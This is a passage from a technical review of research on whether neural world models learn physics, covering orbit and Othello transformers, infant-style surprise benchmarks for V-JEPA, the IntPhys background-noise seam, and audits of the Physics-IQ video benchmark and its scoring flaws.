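| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
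| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five copies give the same answer for both lists that end on cell 2, so R-IB is 0.8. Copy 3 gives different answers, although the counter is in the same place. Comparing each of those two lists with the one that ends on cell 3, in all five copies, gives ten pairs of answers. Five of the pairs differ, so D-IB is 0.5. That is about as high as one should expect, because the rules are random and two different cells get the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A model needs to score well on both, since one that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

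They ran this version on a row of cells like the one above and on Othello. With five cells, a transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. On Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62. The models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is all they need to predict a move. This seems slightly at odds with the earlier finding that probes can read the Othello board from a network's activity, but both can be true if the network stores the board and then generalises using these coarser groups.

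The Othello scores also show a weakness in the probe. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the trained one. But after both learned to report which player had more tiles, the trained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. Pretraining taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture. Across network designs, though, higher scores tended to go with better transfer.

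For orbits, Vafa and colleagues used a continuous version of the test with 100 small training sets. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned it to predict force. Under Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. When given the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly. Using a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, the team analysed the network's predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Five separate samples gave five different laws, none of them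 Newton's. Three left out the distance, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$.

The comparison with the oracle is better evidence than the nested cosines, because a search that has to return a formula will return one even for noisy predictions. The oracle also worked by copying, using the two nearest known cases, but it measured nearness in the true state. From its predictions, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The data were therefore good enough, and the network's difficulty was that it did not treat situations with similar physics as similar.

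### The objection to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may damage what it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network frozen. They trained a linear probe to predict the force from one of the network's later layers, then tested it on 50 datasets outside the training range. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. The researchers attribute the fine-tuned network's low score to its fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. During fine-tuning, the network's activity lost some of its information about speed and distance but retained information about mass.

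This weakens the conclusion that Vafa and colleagues drew, but I doubt that it overturns it.

The probe's forces were still off by about 25 per cent on average, and a formula search on its output returned a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover function of distance and mass. Probes can also mislead. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), four of six untrained networks passed the threshold that the same researchers had earlier taken as a sign of learned physics. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, could read a pendulum's energy perfectly from a network's activity, but overwriting that energy value didn't change the network's next prediction. The orbit network probably holds a rough trace of the force but doesn't use it when learning a new task. That still fails the criterion of using one state across tasks, though it is a milder failure than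 having no trace at all.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how the network received its data. The 7,000 bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin is about two million kilometres wide. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn the positions of all the bins from examples, including that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these lists after training had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circular orbit, mapped through them, became four blurry clouds. A network with such inaccurate positions can hardly calculate distances or their squares.

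Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy of feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With a moderate amount of noise, plain numbers beat bins at every training set size.

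Even then the network didn't calculate forces. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten its memory. If $\Delta t$ is a short time step and $GM$ the strength of the sun's pull, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{\|\vec r_i\|^3}$$

The first two terms move the planet in a straight line at its current speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that receives only two positions has to find something equivalent to that last term. Linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 from the network with a memory of two positions, and about 0.9 from the one with a memory of 100. For the shape of the ellipse, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 with the short memory and 0.998 with the long one. The long-memory network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues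 it.

The long-memory network also made better forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured fitting Keplerian orbits, and the network calculated Newtonian forces only when the researchers prevented it from fitting curves through many points.

### How much physics the researchers supplied

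Using plain coordinates assumes that nearby numbers represent nearby places, and a similar assumption holds for almost any physical quantity. Noisy training assumes only that inputs contain errors. The two-step memory makes a stronger assumption, that position and velocity determine future motion. This is a large part of what Newton contributed, and Liu and colleagues chose it because they already knew the physics. They did not supply the inverse-square law or the direction of the force, and the network learned a usable version of both.

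Their simulation was also easier than the original. Every planet circled a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position. In the original data, the star's mass varied and was not in the input. A network with a two-step memory could not have worked out a new star's mass, because two positions give a speed but no acceleration, and it would have needed at least a third. Liu and colleagues tested for forces with linear probes, which do not show whether the network would use those forces on a new task.

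Other teams build more physics into the model or its training. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar orbit predictor to also estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, using labels from the simulator. Its forecasts improved, even though they do not use this estimate. For pendulums filmed in a simulator, the team replaced the step-by-step prediction of image descriptions with a learned energy function and a standard equation solver. The average error in the angle over 20 seconds fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians for a simple pendulum and from 1.13 to 0.04 for a damped one. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a similar step for video generators. After ordinary training, the method rewards the generator for motion with constant acceleration. The generator then does better on higher drops, faster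 throws and steeper ramps than those in its training data.

These are good ways to build a simulator, but they are weak evidence that a model can learn physical laws by learning to predict, because researchers largely wrote in the rule that holds outside the training range. The shaken-lamp experiment is more informative. Li and colleagues gave their generators the ceiling's motion and two numbers for the lamp's length, but when they entered a wrong length, the lamp still swung at the rate that matched the length shown in the picture.

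### Fluids and other fields

A network trained on one system can succeed by learning patterns specific to that system. Some researchers therefore train a network on many simulations of fluids, gases and waves, where the state is a grid of values, hoping it will learn principles that apply to other systems.

Most tests so far change the conditions but keep the same equations. Internò and colleagues studied networks trained to predict the next state of three simulated gas flows: a turbulent layer, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They tested the networks on cooling rates, stages of the star's life and gas densities outside the training data. In the turbulent layer, a linear probe and a formula search gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. This result is less impressive because the pressure was one of the network's inputs. For the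 star, the search found a similar term plus a correction for moving gas. For the supernova, which the networks forecast badly, the linear probe's correlation was at most about 0.2, and the formula made no physical sense.

Unseen equations are a harder test, because the network has to work out from the opening frames which forces are acting. Walrus, a model that the research group Polymathic AI released in late 2025, was trained on nineteen kinds of simulation, from plasmas to sound waves. It forecast new systems better than earlier pretrained models, but it did so after further training on those systems, which makes the result hard to interpret. On the supernova, Internò and colleagues found that full fine-tuning cut the error in the energy from about 140 per cent to 18 per cent in a network that had learned very little beforehand, so most of that skill must have come from the new data. A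 cleaner test would leave one equation out of the training set, show the network a few frames of a system that obeys it, and allow no further training.

Such networks may also not use the physical quantities that can be read from their activity. Liao and Cao could read a flow's energy from the activity of Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million weights, but the model's next forecast hardly depended on that information. This need not be a fault, since a network can predict the next frame of a flow without computing its total energy. It matters more outside the training range. In their smaller experiments, a probe could read the right quantity equally well from two networks, but the one whose predictions depended on that quantity was about seven times as accurate outside that range.

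## Surprise tests taken from infant research

A latent predictor such as V-JEPA has learned from years of ordinary video, so researchers can't choose its training range as they could with the simulated balls and planets. It also produces no frames to inspect. Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who can't say what they expect to happen, and AI researchers have borrowed their solution, which is to test for surprise.

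### From looking time to prediction error

In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had just lost interest in that movement. The psychologists concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there.

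In the violation-of-expectation method, the experimenter shows a possible and an impossible event that are otherwise alike, and checks which gets the stronger reaction. Spelke and others later used it to study whether infants expect objects to be solid and to move along unbroken paths.

Looking time is indirect evidence, and in 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues argued that infants may prefer the full swing simply because it contains more movement. The 1985 study controlled for this by also placing the box beside the screen, where it did not block the full swing, and the infants then showed no such preference. The same concern and the same kind of control apply to the models below.

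With a model, researchers replace looking time with prediction error:

$$S = d(\text{prediction}, \text{observation})$$

V-JEPA uses a clip's first frames to predict its own description of the later frames, and $d$ is the average absolute difference between the predicted description and its description of the actual frames. $S$, which researchers call "surprise", measures only how far off the prediction was.

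*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a benchmark of clips made with a game engine. It covers three principles: objects don't pop in or out of existence, they keep their shape, and they don't jump from place to place. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, each clip starts with one or two objects, a screen hides them, and the clip ends with one or two objects. The clips where the number stays the same are possible, and the clips where it changes are impossible. The two possible clips together contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, so no single frame shows whether a clip is possible.

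Riochet and colleagues scored models in two ways. The relative error rate is the share of matched sets in which the model rates the impossible clips as more plausible than the possible ones. The absolute error rate compares clips across all the sets, so a model has to rate a possible clip from a cluttered scene above an impossible one from a simple scene. Their own networks, which predicted the outlines of objects, had a relative error of about 7 per cent when an object vanished in plain view and 52 per cent, no better than guessing, when it vanished behind the screen. People rating single clips got 18 per cent wrong in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, and 47 per cent wrong for jumps that happened behind the screen.

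### V-JEPA and the claim of learned intuition

The best-known result with this method comes from *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta. They tested V-JEPA without further training. The model predicted ahead from many starting points in each clip, and the clip with the higher average prediction error counted as its choice of the impossible one. V-JEPA picked the right clip in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP (simulated scenes covering more concepts) and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab (real filmed scenes).

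For scores by concept, they trained a mid-sized V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the concepts on which training made a statistically significant difference:

| Concept | Test | V-JEPA (% of pairs) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
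| Objects follow unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Objects need support to stay up | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

Training made no significant difference to V-JEPA's results on solidity, collisions and constant colour in GRASP, or on solidity and gravity in InfLevel-lab. V-JEPA therefore did best on whether an object is still there and worst on what happens when two objects interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that the model receives too few frames per second. The solidity and gravity tests in InfLevel-lab also depend on an earlier scene, such as one that shows whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA's memory of three or four seconds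 is too short to retain it.

The team ran the same tests on VideoMAEv2, which has a similar design but predicts pixels, and it scored only slightly above untrained networks. They also showed pairs of clips to two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did little better when asked which clip was impossible.

From this, Garrido and colleagues drew a conclusion about infants as well as machines. According to the core knowledge hypothesis, developed by Spelke and others, people are born with, or develop very early, specialised systems for representing objects, space and number. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA acquires physical intuition without such systems, so these systems need not be built in. Even a model trained on 128 hours of video scored above 70 per cent on each IntPhys concept.

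That figure counts only distinct videos. The team fixed total training at the equivalent of 30 years, so the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, which is nothing like an infant's first week. Even if V-JEPA had learned these principles from prediction alone, that would show only that a learner can acquire them without built-in knowledge, and infants might still have such knowledge.

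For each concept, the team also used the context length (the number of frames the model sees before predicting) that produced the best score. They argue that this tests whether the model has the necessary information at all, and say that a fixed context of two frames lowers V-JEPA's scores only slightly. But *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA, with a fixed two-frame context, scored 50.7 per cent on GRASP, which is chance. The two teams may have used networks of different sizes, but a result that depends this much on the set-up is hard to rely on.

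### A seam in the IntPhys clips

The 98 per cent score on IntPhys has a more serious problem. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues reported in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that a program with no notion of objects or motion could solve nearly all of the benchmark's 6,480 pairs. One of the team, Emmanuel Dupoux, also worked on IntPhys and on the V-JEPA study.

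The flaw comes from the matching that was supposed to make the test fair. An impossible clip joins the beginning of one recording to the end of another, and because each recording has its own faint background noise, the noise changes at the join. This happens while the screen is still up, seconds before it drops and the viewer can see that the object is missing. The program finds the first frame at which the two clips of a pair differ and picks the clip whose still background changes more at that point as the impossible one.

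Villar-Corrales and colleagues removed the seam by copying background pixels from the possible clip. On the corrected clips, their own latent predictor, which learns from both video and sound, scored 70.8 per cent, down from 99.4 per cent. That was the best score of any model they tested on those clips and well above chance, but the drop suggests that much of V-JEPA's 98 per cent came from the seam. It also weakens Garrido's findings about how much data and how large a network V-JEPA needs, because those experiments used the original clips.

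This problem doesn't affect GRASP and InfLevel-lab, which are separate benchmarks. On InfLevel-lab, Villar-Corrales and colleagues found much the same pattern as Garrido's team. Their encoders scored 78 per cent on hidden objects, but every model they tested performed at chance on solidity and gravity.

### IntPhys 2

Meta built a harder test before anyone reported the seam, because V-JEPA's scores on the first one were close to the maximum. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) has 1,416 clips in more realistic settings, with detailed backgrounds, shadows and, in many clips, a moving camera. Objects can disappear from view because something blocks them or the camera turns away, and they stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. The benchmark tests object permanence, constancy of shape and other properties, continuous movement, and solidity. In one solidity scene, a silver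 ball rolls down a path towards a brick obstacle and bounces off it or passes through it.

| | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | Original IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos (2025 version) | 49.4 | 85.4 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' scores are generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. NVIDIA's Cosmos, which learned to generate pictures, scored 85.4 per cent on the original IntPhys, almost as high as V-JEPA 2. That result doesn't fit well with Garrido's argument that predicting descriptions works and predicting pictures doesn't.

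By late 2026 the vision-language models had moved ahead, reversing the ranking of early 2025. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite IntPhys 2 scores of 77.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both judging one clip at a time, which is harder than comparing pairs. The models they scored by prediction error were all still at chance, even with pairs. Latent predictors may still have learned something, because *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that simple probes could separate possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy, using the internal activity of either latent predictors or video generators.

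### Pairs and single clips

A person who sees a ball pass through a wall knows at once that something is wrong, without needing a possible version of the event for comparison. To do the same, a model would need a single error threshold that marks events as impossible in any scene.

In Garrido's data, the paired test is much easier than judging single clips. On the clips about hidden objects, the impossible clip's error was on average about 0.008 higher than its twin's, but the errors of possible clips varied from scene to scene with a standard deviation of about 0.016, twice that difference. Comparing the two clips in a pair cancels out the difficulty of the scene, which judging a single clip can't do. On the larger IntPhys test set, the biggest V-JEPA got 0.3 per cent of these pairs wrong, and 38 per cent when clips from different scenes were compared using the same average error.

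Using the highest error in each clip instead of the average reduced that 38 per cent to 19 per cent. The rate for people was 24 per cent, so Garrido's team could say that V-JEPA matched or beat them. But these clips also contain the seam, which probably helped the model.

### A ball above a platform or a gap

Even in a well-matched pair, the clips must differ somewhere, and the impossible one may have a higher error only because its movement is harder to predict, not because it breaks physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), from two Bulgarian high schools, tested for this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They used a set-up similar to the 1985 control with the box beside the screen.

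They simulated a ball falling towards a small platform, which is solid in half of the scenes and has a gap in the middle in the other half. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling until it lands on a lower one. Stopping over the gap and falling through the solid platform are physically impossible, while the other two outcomes are normal. The ball's two possible paths are the same in both settings. If prediction error measured impossibility, it would be higher for falling when the platform is solid and for stopping when it has a gap.

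The scene had 256 versions, which varied in ball size, starting position, camera and colour. Each version came in four combinations of platform and path, and each combination in three colourings: the original, a colour shift throughout the clip, and the same shift starting partway through. This gave 3,072 clips. V-JEPA 2 took the first 12 frames (one second) as input and predicted the next 36.

Stopping had the higher average error in both settings. Hristov and colleagues also tried to turn the error into a detector. They used 24 other versions of the scene to find the threshold that best separated possible from impossible clips, and then applied it unchanged to the 256. With the original colours, the results were:

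| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| What the ball should do | Stop | Fall |
| Average error, impossible minus possible | −0.0067 | +0.0069 |
| Possible clips wrongly flagged | 100% | 37.9% |
| Impossible clips missed | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy | 27.1% | 80.7% |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of possible clips that the threshold passes and the share of impossible clips that it flags. Across both settings, accuracy is 53.9 per cent, and the threshold flags about 69 per cent of the possible clips. On the solid platform, it flags every clip of a ball landing normally.

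Testing only the gap would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 understands support, since its accuracy there was 80.7 per cent on single clips. On the platform it was 27.1 per cent, far below chance, so the model's prediction error seems to depend on the path of the ball and not on whether that path is possible. The model may predict that the ball keeps falling whatever is under it, or it may expect the ball to stop but predict the details of the stop badly. Hristov and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and they don't claim that V-JEPA 2 has no physical knowledge. Their experiment also covers only one kind of rendered scene, with a few cameras and colours.

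### Still frames and colours

Other changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. Hristov and colleagues cut 192 videos of objects colliding, toppling and being pushed by water into short windows, then made frozen versions of each window by repeating a single frame. Although a frozen clip should be easy to predict, the original's error was no higher than the average of its frozen versions in about 84 per cent of windows. Shifting the colours of a whole clip, or darkening it, lowered the error slightly. The scoring code in this experiment let the model process all 16 frames before hiding the last four, so the result applies to that scoring method, not to true forecasting.

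Hristov's team also tested three models that take actions as input. One was *LeWorldModel* (2026), whose developers had reported higher error when an object suddenly teleports. In a task where an agent pushes a block, all three models had more error when given the wrong action for the same outcome, so they do use the action. But a change of colour raised the error more. For DINO-WM, a colour shift in a motionless scene added 0.050 to the error, compared with 0.003 for a reversed action.

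### Six checks for a claim of surprise

Hristov and colleagues turn these experiments into six checks on any claim that prediction error measures physical surprise. No model in their study passed all six.

| Check | What researchers do | What Hristov and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Fit a linear probe to the frozen activity and test it on new scenes | V-JEPA 2: 57.9% on possible versus impossible, where guessing gives 50% |
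| Geometry | Measure how far changes of appearance and of physics move the activity at each layer | A colour shift moved V-JEPA 2's activity by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos at the first layer, and by 8% at the last |
| Action | Keep the outcome and change the action | Wrong actions raised the error in all three models that take actions |
| Appearance and stillness | Change the colour or freeze a frame | The error changed, sometimes downwards |
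| Physical validity | Compare possible with impossible events separately in each condition | V-JEPA 2 had the order backwards on the solid platform |
| Calibration | Set a threshold on some scenes and apply it unchanged to others | 53.9% accuracy, with 69% of possible clips flagged |

The first two checks test what the network represents, and a good result on them is weak evidence about the error. V-JEPA 2 contains some information about which events are possible, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) traces where in its layers this appears. But when Hristov's team tried to predict differences in error, the geometry of the network's activity added almost nothing to the predictions they could make from the type of scene and the visible motion.

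For a claim about surprise, physical validity and calibration matter most, and V-JEPA 2 failed both. Garrido's study partly tested physical validity, since its pairs cover several concepts, but it didn't show the same movement in a setting where that movement is possible. Adding this test to most existing benchmarks would take little work.

A reasonable seventh check is whether the model's error is higher at the place and time where the violation is visible. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marks the parts of each clip where the possible and impossible versions differ, and compares the error there with the error over the whole picture. For a small V-JEPA early in its training, the two methods gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7 per cent). In 19 of these, the whole-picture score was right and the local score was wrong, so the model got credit for errors elsewhere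 in the scene. But one large V-JEPA scored higher with the local method, rising from about 68 to 73 per cent on unbroken movement. Psychologists have similarly found that infants' gaze at a particular region can reveal a reaction that total looking time doesn't show.

Engineers who use the error to improve video generators view it more favourably. *PhysForce* (2026) trains a generator with a reward for clips that V-JEPA predicts well, and argues that this does more than reward smooth motion. The paper reports that earlier rewards of this kind made videos look more plausible to people and improved scores on a benchmark of real filmed events. It restricts the reward to the parts of the picture that change and filters out clips that are static, too busy or visually degraded, because a generator could otherwise earn the reward without better physics. This use needs only a ranking of clips, so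 a reversed ranking is a bigger problem than the lack of a reliable threshold. If the reward were based on the raw error from Hristov's platform scenes, a generator would earn more for a ball that falls through the platform than for one that lands on it.

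## Comparing generated videos with real physical events

Researchers can check a video generator's predictions by filming a real event, giving the generator the beginning, and comparing its continuation with the rest of the recording. The main difficulty is that an experiment never runs exactly the same way twice, so a fair score has to allow for some difference.

### How Physics-IQ works

The best-known test of this kind is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced in January 2025 in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They staged 66 experiments on solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They ran each one twice and filmed it with fixed cameras on the left, centre and right, producing 396 eight-second clips. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of toppling dominoes, so a model that copies ordinary domino videos will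 show too many falling.

The test has four steps:

1. The researchers cut each clip after three seconds, at a moment they chose by hand. In the domino clip, the first domino has tipped but hasn't yet touched the second.
2. The generator receives either the three seconds of video or only the last frame of them, usually with a text description, and produces the next five seconds.
3. A program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame, in both the real and the generated clip. The result is a map of where things move.
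4. The program compares the two clips using four measures.

Three of the measures are overlaps between motion maps. An overlap is the area that moves in both clips divided by the area that moves in either, so it runs from 0 to 1. The spatial overlap compares where anything moved at any time. The spatiotemporal overlap compares the maps frame by frame, so it also reflects when the movement happened. The weighted overlap accounts for how much movement there was at each place, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels, which also picks up changes in colour or shape.

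To set a ceiling, the program scores the second take against the first as if a model had generated it. The average overlaps are only 0.68 in space, 0.54 in space and time, and 0.58 for the weighted version. The original score divides a model's average overlaps by these figures, takes the mean of the three results, and subtracts the model's extra pixel error, so a real second take scores 100.

### The first results

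In the first study, the best generator, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given the three seconds of video. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 from a single frame. OpenAI's Sora came last of eight with 10.0, partly because it kept cutting to new camera angles despite instructions not to. This failure to follow instructions is weak evidence about how well Sora predicts physical events such as falling balls.

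Motamed and colleagues also measured realism by having Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out the generated clip from pairs of real and generated clips. It was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to chance, but 86.9 per cent for one version of Google's Lumiere. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46, p = 0.25). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, so this result does not establish the often-repeated conclusion that the two are unrelated. The correlation is also negative only because of Sora. The study does show that a model's videos can look convincing and still get the physics wrong.

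People largely agreed with the physics scores. When participants had to choose the more plausible of a real and a generated clip, they picked the generated one in only 3 of 200 trials. When they compared two generators, they preferred the one with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four comparisons, and the two generators in the fourth had nearly equal scores.

### The 2026 audit

Physics-IQ soon became a target for developers, so errors in the test mattered more. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 198 first-take clips and found unclear prompts for 69. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but the brush was rotating and the platform was still. Another left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a duck. They also found stray motion in 59 recordings, such as movement of the mechanical grabbers that release falling objects,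 which the program had counted as part of the physics. The paper gives the share of refined samples as 57.6 per cent, but its counts give 54.5 per cent, because 20 clips had both problems.

The team rewrote the prompts, froze the stray motion, and replaced the formula. The old one averaged over the whole dataset before dividing, so experiments that repeat almost perfectly had more influence than those that don't. The new one scores each clip $n$ separately:

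$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the generated clip's value, $r$ is the second take's value, and $M$ runs over the three overlaps. The error ratio has the second take's value on top because a lower error is better. For example, if a generated clip has overlaps of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 and a pixel error of 0.02, and the second take has overlaps of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50 and a pixel error of 0.01, the four ratios are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and their mean is 0.475. The final score is the average of these means over all clips, times 100.

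| Generator | Original test | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |

All six generators started from a single image. Four of the 15 pairs of generators reversed order, which gives a Kendall's τ of about 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. It lost the most when the team removed the stray motion, so part of its lead had probably come from movement unrelated to the experiment. The new formula by itself changed no rankings.

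The audit also found that Sora 2's score with the original prompts fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 13.5 that December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation between runs. Companies can change hosted models without announcing it, so reported scores for these models should include the test date.

### Scores in late 2026

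The table gives results for videos generated from a single image and from three seconds of video. "Selection" means that the system generates several clips and a program picks one, in some cases by how well V-JEPA 2 predicts it.

| System | Date | Test | From an image | From video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | January 2025 | Original | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | June 2026 | Original | 43.8 | 59.7 |
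| Cosmos 3 Super with selection | June 2026 | Original | 48.9 | 63.4 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | October 2026 | Verified | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a built-in forecast and selection | October 2026 | Verified | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| MiniMax H3 with selection | November 2026 | Verified | 44.5 | |
| MiniMax H3 with event planning | November 2026 | Verified | 38.4 | 47.4 |

The June figures come from *Cosmos 3* and the October ones from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), which adds a V-JEPA forecast of the scene to the generator's internal activity. That paper also reports 51.2 and 55.1 for another version. That version was trained on the centre-camera recordings of the same experiments and tested only on the left and right views, so it had already seen how each experiment ends.

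Scores on the original test roughly doubled in about 18 months, which is real progress, but small differences mean much less. When generating video from an image, the unmodified MiniMax H3 scored 39.8 on the public leaderboard, 40.6 in *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and 36.4 in *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The selection method in *SPAR* added 3.9 points, and planning events a short clip at a time added 2.0 in *Get the Next Moment Right*. Both gains are about as large as the differences between the starting scores. Cosmos 3 Nano scored about 30 in one set-up and 37 in another, where Claude Opus 5 had rewritten the prompts into NVIDIA's preferred format.

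Zhang and colleagues' method also addresses a problem from the surprise tests, where V-JEPA 2's prediction error is low for some scenes whatever happens in them. Their program makes frozen versions of each candidate clip by repeating single frames, then subtracts the clip's error from the frozen versions' error. On the same candidates, this scored 44.5, against 42.9 for choosing by raw error.

Liu and colleagues compared 100 clips from each of two generators with the real recordings by hand and found that most failures were missing or wrong events. In one clip, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table. Errors in speed and position often followed from a wrong event, so many low scores reflect a wrong basic outcome rather than slightly wrong timing.

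### When several outcomes are possible

Physics-IQ compares each generated clip with one recording, although many experiments could have gone differently. Li and Wang (2026), in *What One Sample Cannot See*, show that this can give bad predictions better scores. Suppose a ball on a ridge rolls one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal chance. A good model produces each outcome half the time. Its squared error is 0 when it matches the recording and 4 when it doesn't, so the average is 2. A model that always leaves the ball on the ridge has an error of 1, so it scores better even though the ball never stays there.

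The motion maps have a similar flaw. Two frames without any movement count as a perfect match, so a generator often scores best by keeping an object still when its movement is uncertain. If the best expected overlap is 0.3 when the object does move, keeping it still gives a higher expected score unless the probability of movement is at least 77 per cent.

Li and Wang tested this on real generators by cutting the number of noise-removal steps from the usual 35 or 50 to two. The two-step clips are blurry and often stop moving early, yet CogVideoX's official score rose from 0.301 to 0.356. They propose generating two clips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for each recording $y$, and subtracting half the distance between them:

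$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(x_1,y)+d(x_2,y)\right]-\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

If $d$ is distance in metres, the good model of the ball scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and the model that leaves the ball on the ridge scores 1 − 0 = 1. Lower is better, so the good model has the better score. In a full score built on this idea, higher is better. All five generators scored lower on two-step clips, and CogVideoX fell from 0.737 to 0.607.

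The ranking of the generators at their normal settings changed too. HunyuanVideo 1.5 fell from second of five on the official score to last on the new one, while Wan 2.1 rose from last to second. The new score needs more testing before anyone should prefer its ranking, but single-clip comparisons can't show which of two similar models predicts better.

A smaller problem with the ceiling is that 14 of the 66 centre-camera pairs of takes in the released data are identical files. If the Verified formula uses those pairs as they are, the numerator of the error ratio is zero, and every imperfect model gets nothing for that quarter of the score.

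### Fixed ratios between two objects

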